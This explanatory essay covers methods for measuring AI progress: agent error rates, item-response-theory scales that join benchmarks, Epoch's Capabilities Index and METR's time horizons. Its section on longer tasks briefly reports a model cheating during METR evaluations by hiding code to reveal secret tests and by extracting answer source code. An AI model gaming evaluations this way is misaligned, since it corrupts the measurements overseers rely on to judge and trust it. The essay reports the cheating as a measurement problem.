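These results are good reason to doubt that METR's data show a falling risk, but they are weaker evidence that the risk rises. In the newer release, none of the ten leading models had a shift clearly below one doubling when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start, in a way that human working time doesn't fully capture. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint written with extensive help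 from AI, and Zhao says in it that the data cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to do that.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with artificial tasks, testing nine mostly older models in more than 10,000 runs. The tasks included tracking account balances, editing a piece of text in a fixed order, and following a chain of links with a search tool. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant error rate fit the results better than a straight decline or a sudden drop. Yet accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal takes as evidence of a rising risk. But that average includes steps after a model has already gone wrong, so it could fall because mistakes lead to more mistakes, even if the risk of a first mistake never changed.

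The link-following task gives more direct evidence. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at 2 and 4 steps, and 87% of the time at 8. A constant error rate would predict about 75% success at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% at 8 steps to 27% at 16, where a constant error rate would predict 45%. All the results for this task are close to multiples of 1/15, which suggests about 15 runs at each length. The individual figures are therefore imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop for Qwen2.5-72B.

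Mittal's forecasts also show how one average error rate can mislead. Mittal reports a mean accuracy per step of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is only 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The projections could be averages of separate curves for each combination of model and task, in which case a few combinations with almost no errors would keep the average up at 100 steps. Forecasting a particular agent's success requires its own error rate on the kind of task it will do.

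Self-correction changes the calculation in the agent's favour. If an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps but notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, only e(1 − c) of the steps do lasting damage, and the length at 50% success becomes about

0.69/(e(1 − c)).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step that repairs nine out of ten mistakes therefore has a 50% chance of completing about 690 steps, the same as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. A benchmark of single steps would rank the second agent far higher. Repair rates may also change faster than step accuracy. METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting to its mistakes and less likely to repeat actions that had already failed. Mittal, however, found that agents rarely recovered from errors.

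The two experiments on conversation history also had different results. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by removing earlier turns, but when Mittal shortened the history and passed forward a summary of the current state, success fell faster with task length. This is possibly because removing history deletes both old mistakes and useful working. In the adding task, a model needs little more than the latest total, but in other tasks it may need its earlier reasoning to detect an error.

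## Putting many tests on one scale

Models soon become too capable for a single test to tell them apart, so tracking a longer trend requires combining tests of different difficulty. The raw scores can't be joined into one series, because 40% on a hard test may reflect more capability than 90% on an easy one.

Examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different exams. A common solution is item response theory (IRT), which estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. In one standard version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

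chance = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic curve, θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The remaining term, a, is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. An examiner can use the formula to compare two people who never sat the same exam, provided that enough other people sat both.

Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula from the first section, score = σ(α(C − D)), has the same form, but it predicts a model's average score on a benchmark instead of its answer to one question. They used averages because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. This gave them far more data, but it makes the result depend on how test makers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give the same answers about twice the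 weight.

### Joining two tests through one model

Suppose three models come out a year apart, and each takes an easy test and a hard test of 100 questions.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 27% | 1% |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | 99% | 73% |

Progress seems to slow sharply on the easy test, where the gains are 61 points and then 11, but it seems to speed up sharply on the hard test, where they are 11 points and then 61. Model B links the two tests because it is the only model that scores between 10% and 90% on both.

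If the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model's capability is the logit of its score on that test, which is −1 for A and 2 for B. B's 12% on the hard test is a logit of −2. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 2 units above B's capability, at 4. C's 73% on the hard test is a logit of 1, which puts C's capability at 5. Progress was steady, because capability rose by 3 units from A to B and by 3 units from B to C.

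The weak point is the assumption that both tests have the same slope. B's two scores show how far apart the tests are if the slope is known, but they can't show how much capability one logit on the hard test represents. Other slopes fit the four scores away from the extremes equally well:

| Assumed slope of hard test | Difficulty of hard test | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C | Predicted score of A on hard test | Predicted score of C on easy test |
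| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2.9% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.03% | 97.1% |

Progress doubled, held steady or halved, depending on the slope. Only A's one correct answer on the hard test and C's one mistake on the easy test could distinguish the three cases. A's correct answer could be a lucky guess, and C's mistake could be due to a wrong answer key.

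A second linking model would help us compare the two tests' slopes. If a fourth model scored 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, it would be about one logit above B on both, which would imply equal slopes. On tests of 100 questions that estimate would still be rough, so a reliable scale needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

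### Fitting 38 benchmarks at once

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, nearly all from 2023 or later. If every model had taken every test, there would be 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of the possible scores are missing. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use consistent settings. Others come from outside sources that may give different models different prompts or tools.

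With this many links, the calculation can't proceed one test at a time as it did above. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusts all of them together to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for large parameter values. This penalty, called regularisation, stops a capability or difficulty from going towards infinity when all the relevant scores are close to 0% or 100%. The program doesn't use release dates or the amount of computation used in training, so a steady trend over time would not come from an assumption about either.

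The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. In the three-model example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. For B on the hard test, 1 × (2 − 4) and 0.5 × (4 − 8) both equal −2.

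Ho and colleagues make both choices by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, the easy benchmark from the first section, at 0 and its slope at 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes. When they used other benchmarks as the reference, the estimates changed very little.

Because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, a capability of 2 is not twice a capability of 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If the assumed curve is right, differences can still be compared, because capability is on an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal gains. The next section covers objections to that assumption.

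### What the joined scale shows

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has 2.65. Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's progress is about the same as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues checked whether this rate depended on particular tests by re-estimating it 100 times, randomly dropping some of the benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The period mattered more, as adding the roughly 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. They trust the earlier scores less because few of those models were evaluated on the same tests.

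They also checked whether developers might have trained their models to do well on certain benchmarks, by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with ones that none had. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large.

METR's time horizons provide an outside check on the scale, since METR uses its own tasks. Ho and colleagues took the models that appeared in both datasets, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and used the line to predict the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Using the logit of GPQA Diamond scores alone gave an R² of 0.75. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common, the median R² was 0.62. For SWE-bench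 Verified it was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average for every model. FrontierMath gave a higher R² than the joined scale, at 0.97, but with only about ten models.

An R² of 0.85 is good evidence that the joined scale is more useful than a typical single test. It is weaker evidence that capability and time horizon measure the same thing, because both rise with time and any two rising series will correlate. The fitted relationship is

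time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

so 0.55 units multiply the time horizon by 7.6. This corresponds to a doubling about every four months, or between 3.4 and 5.0 months across the confidence interval for the trend.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a clipped line, in which the score rises linearly with capability until it reaches 100% and then stays there. In cross-validation, where they predicted each tenth of the scores from the other nine tenths, the two curves performed almost identically. The sigmoid had an R² of 0.864 and the clipped line 0.868, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. The sigmoid was better by 18 units on the AIC, which measures fit to the scores used in fitting, but the AIC values imply typical errors of about 7 points for both curves.

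The near-tie matters because the two curves treat high scores differently, and these data can't show which is right. On the clipped line, a rise from 90% to 95% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 55%, while on the sigmoid it represents almost four times the gain.

The method tends to overestimate the difficulty of a new test when nearly every model scores close to zero on it. For example, if the best model scores 2% on a test with a slope of 1, the test's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's ability. If the fit sets the difficulty 2 units too high, it predicts a score of 0.3% and misses by less than 2 points. If it sets the difficulty 2 units too low, it predicts 13% and misses by 11 points. The squared error is about 40 times as large in the second case, so the scores give much stronger evidence against low estimates than against high ones. A test that looks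 years away from being solved may therefore turn out to be much closer once a few models begin to solve it.

The scale is also based on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81, so a single number captures most of the differences between models on those benchmarks. That number can still mislead someone choosing a model for a particular job.

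### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same approach to new results in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the previous section used. It lists 41 benchmarks in the index and publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI fixes the two free choices with two models instead of a benchmark, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

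These two models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. The original trend of 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The same conversion puts GPT-4 at 125 and o3 at 146.7, compared with 126.2 and 147.1 in a table Epoch published in 2026. The two versions share much of their data, so their agreement confirms that the method is stable but doesn't establish that it is correct.

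The figure of 14 points a year is for reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. That finding depends on the scale, so the next section examines it.

In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method for fitting the index, leaving the formula unchanged. The new method produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. Epoch reports the average of each model's capability range as its ECI, with an interval that contains the middle 90%. Epoch AI's page *Alexander Barry*, about the researcher who leads the work, says the method gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between models.

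The current methodology, as Epoch AI describes it, also treats scores near the limits differently. Each benchmark has its own level of random variation, which shrinks as the expected score p approaches 0% or 100%:

standard deviation = 2s√(p(1 − p)),

where s is the variation at a score of 50%. At 95%, the variation is 0.44 times as large. A single test's reading of capability is therefore 2.3 times as uncertain at 95% as at 50%, compared with 5.3 times under the previous section's assumption of constant variation.

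Scores of exactly 0% or 100% are still a problem because the statistical distribution Epoch uses can't produce them, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. It also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each test's range. So a model that is too good for most existing tests can't get an ECI until harder ones exist.

Slopes differ widely between tests, as Epoch shows with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, the coding test described earlier, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

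| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The same rate of model improvement makes scores rise quickly on ARC-AGI and slowly on WeirdML. Because its scores rise more steeply, ARC-AGI separates similar models better, but WeirdML stays useful for longer.

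The two reference models have no uncertainty, so each interval describes a model's position relative to them. In the 2026 table, which predates the change of method, the interval is 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1 and 86 to 103 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023 with an ECI of 96. Comparisons between the best models of 2026 are reasonably precise, but the gap between their scores and those of early 2023 models is much less certain.

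Developers have begun to make their own versions of such a scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

### METR's time horizon

METR combines tests by measuring how long each task takes a person, rather than estimating its difficulty from AI models' scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how this allowed METR to combine three sets of tasks, even though no single model could be usefully tested on all three. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third set is HCAST.

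METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

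chance of success = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the change in logits for each doubling of task length. The curve has the same form as the one for benchmarks, with log₂h as capability and log₂t as difficulty.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons in the previous section were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. These horizons are about two doublings apart, and 80% is a logit of 1.39, so β is about 0.7.

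Unlike a success rate, which can't pass 100%, the horizon has no upper limit, because there can always be a longer task. Human time also fixes the scale's unit and zero point, so METR doesn't need a reference model. A new task has a known difficulty before any AI attempts it, which avoids the overestimates that affect new benchmarks in the ECI. But METR has to assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI.

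METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human contractors. They have about five years of experience on average but little background knowledge of the project, so they probably take longer than someone who already works on it. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could finish in two hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with quite different time horizons.

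A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates as they stood in April 2026:

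| Model | Release | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. At the same time, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

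### When the tasks run out

The horizon has no upper limit, but METR calculates it from success rates on a fixed set of tasks, and those rates can't exceed 100%. Suppose, as a simplification, that the tasks range from 1 second to 16 hours and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. That range covers about 16 doublings, so each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks. When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve shifts toward longer tasks by one doubling, and its average score rises by about 6 percentage points.

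That holds while the horizon is well inside the range. With β at 0.7, the gains shrink near the top (the last column is calculated before rounding):

| Rise in time horizon | Average score before | Average score after | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 37.5% | 43.7% | 6.2 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 74.2% | 80.0% | 5.8 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 90.0% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 16 to 32 hours | 93.7% | 96.4% | 2.6 |
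| 64 to 128 hours | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.9 |

METR needs about 1,000 runs to test a model six times on each task, which implies roughly 170 tasks, each worth about 0.6 percentage points. In the simplified suite, a rise in time horizon from 1 to 2 hours depends on about ten tasks, a rise from 16 to 32 hours on four or five, and a rise from 64 to 128 hours on one or two. Above 16 hours, the model succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, so METR has to extend the curve beyond the data to estimate where success would fall to 50%.

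The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a small error in score can become a large error in time horizon when a model scores near the top of the scale. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. In the simplified suite, horizons of 5, 12 and 66 hours correspond to average scores of 87%, 92% and 98%, so an error of about five or six points takes away 7 hours in one direction or adds 54 in the other. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. Small decisions about the fit also affect estimates more near the top of the scale. When METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

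The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive. METR counts a task only if it is a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so METR can't lengthen its scale by joining short tasks together. To measure the length of each long task, several skilled people may have to work for days.

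A changed suite also has to be linked to the old one. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated values for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the two versions agree. Some of the other 19 models were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The early part of the long trend therefore still relies on estimates from the original suite.

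Longer tasks don't stop models from cheating. METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR reported that the resulting horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Near the top of the suite, reclassifying a few runs could move the estimate by many hours.

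By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on just five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Five tasks can show whether a model has particular skills, but they can't support a curve like the one described above.

METR published a larger update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" even as they grow. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. If such estimates replace timed attempts, errors in them become errors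 in the horizon. For example, if the tasks around a model's horizon really take half as long as METR estimates, the reported horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

The models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weak results are compatible with rapid growth in the original time horizon, because the original suite contains only tasks with clear criteria that a computer can check.

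## Whether equal steps on a transformed scale are equal gains

Analysts use the joined scales in the previous section to claim that AI progress is steady or speeding up. Such claims assume that a step of a given size is the same gain anywhere on the scale. Without that assumption, for example, it makes no sense to say that capability rose twice as far in one year as in another. Critics object that nobody has shown the assumption to be true. In their view, converting percentages into logits or ECI points replaces one arbitrary scale with another.

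### What different scales can support

Measurement theory sorts scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Everyday example | Claim about AI that needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | any rising function | places in a race | B is more capable than A |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | degrees Celsius | progress was faster this year than last |
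| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | length in metres | B is twice as capable as A |

A benchmark score measures the number of correct answers on a ratio scale, so 20% is twice as many as 10%. But people usually care about the skill behind the answers, and a pupil who gets six questions right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The dispute is whether a transformation can turn scores into an interval scale of that skill.

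### Different capabilities, identical scores

Suppose a developer's models gain one unit of capability C a year. The models take two tests, one with a difficulty of 1 and the other with a difficulty of 3, and both with a slope of 1. One analyst reports C, a second reports X = e^C, and a third reports Y = ln(1 + C).

| Year | C | X | Y | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
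| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.69 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.10 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.39 | 88% | 50% |

The three analysts predict the same scores because each uses a link function that matches their own scale. If D is the test's difficulty on the first analyst's scale, the first uses σ(C − D), the second X/(X + e^D), and the third σ(e^Y − 1 − D). For the harder test in year 2, the second formula gives 7.4/(7.4 + 20.1), or 27%, the same as the first. Capability rises steadily for the first analyst, almost triples each year for the second, and rises more and more slowly for the third, but no benchmark result could show which of them is right.

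For any rising function g, if an analyst replaces C with g(C) and uses a link function that first converts g(C) back to C, every predicted score stays the same.

The third formula looks contrived, and there is a reason to prefer the first, which Ho and colleagues use. In that formula, the score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, and the curve has the same shape for every benchmark apart from a shift and a stretch. If an analyst requires both properties, enough scores on enough tests will determine the scale except for its zero point and unit. But the shared shape is an assumption about the tests. It requires that on every benchmark a rise from 27% to 50% represent the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, and real benchmarks fit the curve to varying degrees.

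Even a perfect fit would not rule out the second analyst's scale. X is the strength in the Bradley–Terry model, where the score depends only on the ratio of the AI model's strength to the test's. Any data that fit the difference formula fit this ratio formula equally well, so the scores can't show whether equal additions to C or equal additions to X are equal gains.

When slopes differ, the same gain in ability also multiplies the odds of success by different factors on different questions. With the slopes quoted in the previous section, a gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, avoids this by assuming that all questions have the same slope. An analyst could keep only tests with equal slopes, but that would discard much of the data. Mokken scaling instead assumes only that the chance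 of success rises with ability, so it can use many more kinds of test, but it recovers only the order of the models.

The choice of link probably matters less for broad comparisons of models than for measuring how fast they improve. Across models, ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking, which suggests that other reasonable scales would give much the same broad picture. But scales that correlate this closely can still disagree about speed. For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, but the squares rise three times as far over the second half of the range as over the first.

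On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, although many people were more impressed by the earlier step. They suggest that the later step seemed less striking because many notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Another explanation may be that a unit near the top of the scale is a smaller gain than a unit lower down.

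### From answering questions to having a skill

Two critical essays from 2026 extend the objection beyond the link function. One separates two inferences. The first is from the score to the ability to answer such questions, and the second is from that ability to the skill people care about. A better statistical model can strengthen only the first. For example, sprint times are on a ratio scale, and faster footballers tend to be better players, but the difference between two players' sprint times does not measure how much better one is than the other.

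The other essay focuses on how people assemble benchmarks. If a model's score on a set of 300 mathematics problems rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 required. The score would be the same in both cases, so an analyst has to look at which problems the model solved.

Combining many benchmarks may not remove such distortions. Test makers want to distinguish between the models of their day, so they tend to write questions near those models' level, and they often favour the same subjects. The essay suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones. That number is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between tests.

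### Two precedents from schools

Education researchers have dealt with both problems for decades. Under No Child Left Behind, a US education law, officials judged schools partly by the percentage of pupils who scored above a pass mark. Andrew Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, criticised the reliance on this statistic. (He is not the Ho who co-wrote the paper on joining AI benchmarks.)

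A hypothetical example shows why the pass mark matters. Two groups of pupils have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with the second group's average half a standard deviation lower. Every pupil then improves by half a standard deviation, so the gap between the two averages stays the same.

| Pass mark | Percent passing before | Gap before | Percent passing after | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
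| Low (one standard deviation below the first group's initial average) | 84 and 69 | 15 points | 93 and 84 | 9 points |
| High (one standard deviation above it) | 16 and 7 | 9 points | 31 and 16 | 15 points |

If two developers' models improve at the same pace, the gap between their scores will shrink on an easy benchmark and grow on a hard one. Exam pass rates behave the same way, so an official who set a low pass mark would report that the gap between two groups was closing, while one who set a high pass mark would report that it was widening.

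Converting scores to a continuous scale doesn't ensure that equal steps are equal gains. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied how the gap between black and white American pupils' average reading scores changed from kindergarten to third grade. Earlier researchers had found that it grew sharply. Using the same pupils' scores, Bond and Lang searched for order-preserving rescalings that made this growth as small or as large as possible. They also looked for smooth rescalings that made early scores predict later ones as well as possible.

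The table gives the gap in standard deviations for two American surveys, ECLS-K and CNLSY. ECLS-K followed a national sample of children who started kindergarten in 1998, and CNLSY tested the children of women who had taken part in an earlier survey of young people.

| Scale | ECLS-K, kindergarten | ECLS-K, third grade | CNLSY, kindergarten | CNLSY, third grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
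| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Best prediction of later scores | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The gap grew more than sixfold, hardly changed or nearly vanished, depending on the scale. The extreme CNLSY scales are almost step functions, with large jumps between broad tiers of pupils, and Bond and Lang consider such scales implausible. But even on the smooth scales chosen for prediction, the gap grew in one survey and shrank in the other.

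The scale had so much influence partly because the two age groups hardly overlapped. In the ECLS-K, about 95% of children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest score in third grade. Rescaling could therefore stretch the younger children's part of the scale while leaving the older children's part almost unchanged. Scales that cover AI models from both 2023 and 2026 can have the same problem, because the leading models of those years also occupy different parts of the scale.

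Bond and Lang also found that the third-grade test could register larger gaps. If black pupils had received all the lowest scores and white pupils all the highest, the gap on the published ECLS-K scale would have risen from 1.5 to 2.2 standard deviations. As a share of this maximum, the actual gap rose only from 27% to 33%. When they held the pupils' rank order fixed and changed only the spacing between scores, the gap still grew by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations, or between a quarter and just over a third of the published growth.

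### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The same question arises in a current dispute about AI. Epoch AI's April 2026 report on acceleration used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML V2. On the first three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Epoch compared eight curves, listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, y is the capability measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

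| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one bend | the pace may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | the pace rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | the pace rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | the pace rises as a power of time |
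| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | the gains themselves grow exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | y becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch tested the curves by fitting each one to the early data, predicting the later results, then adding one more observation and repeating. For ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months following each fit. It then checked whether dropping a single model, or a block containing a tenth of the days, would change the winner. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers.

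The reasoning split did best across the three measures that accelerated, but several other upward-bending curves did well on each one. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. The conclusion also held when Epoch changed which models it counted and how it handled the time between releases. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, so the reasoning split benefited from hindsight.

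This procedure tests curves on a given vertical axis. All eight curves for ECI used ECI points, and Epoch measured their errors in the same units. Good predictions show that the recorded trend bent upwards on that axis, but they can't show whether an ECI point in 2025 represents as much capability as one in 2023.

The earlier paper by Ho and colleagues dated the acceleration to April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. However, their detector also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so they recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. The estimated date is also some months before reasoning models became common, which fits poorly with the idea that those models caused the acceleration, although a date estimated from a few leading models is imprecise.

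### The case for a measurement artefact

Another explanation, from one of the two critics, is that steady progress could look like acceleration if the tests became more sensitive just as reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate similar models more sharply.

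The formula estimates a slope for each benchmark and corrects for it, so steeper slopes alone don't produce this effect. But gains look too large if the fitted slope is too low, as with the easy and hard tests in the previous section. If the new tests have a true slope of 1.5 but a fitted slope of 1, steady progress will seem to speed up by 50%.

The artefact can therefore arise only if the slopes are wrong or what the scale measures has changed. There is some evidence that the slopes are wrong. The fit penalises large slopes, and when the critic removed the penalty, the new benchmarks became about twice as steep as the old ones instead of 1.5 times. If two is the right figure, the penalty would make gains on new tests look about a third too large (2 divided by 1.5). That would be a serious distortion, but by this rough calculation it is much too small to explain the 95% speed-up that Ho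 and colleagues found.

The second possibility is harder to rule out. When test makers add many reasoning benchmarks, the single capability axis gives more weight to reasoning. Models that are especially good at reasoning then move up the scale, and the new benchmarks get steep slopes because they separate those models from the rest. In that case the steeper slopes would result from the extra weight on reasoning and wouldn't correct for it.

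Epoch AI accepts part of this concern, noting that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused much of their training. If models did improve faster in those fields, and the index also gives those fields more weight, then the index shows a real speed-up in programming and mathematics but exaggerates the speed-up in AI overall.

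The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, which seems to provide independent support, but the critic finds a similar join between two kinds of task in METR's set. The easiest quarter or so are mostly single-step tasks lasting seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks from HCAST. Progress sped up at about the point where the leading models finished the first group and moved into the second.

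The longer tasks are plausibly more sensitive to improvement because more steps have to go right. If a system's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on single steps rises by 0.75 logits. On ten-step tasks with no chance of recovering from an error, its success rate rises from 35% to 60%, or 1.02 logits. The same improvement looks about 1.4 times as large on the longer tasks, yet METR fits one slope to each model's results across tasks of all lengths.

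One result supports the idea that this single slope is a compromise. When the critic changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell by about 25%, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A model that does better on easy tasks shouldn't get a shorter horizon, so this is good evidence that the curve fits the data poorly. It doesn't show how much of the 2024 speed-up comes from the poor fit.

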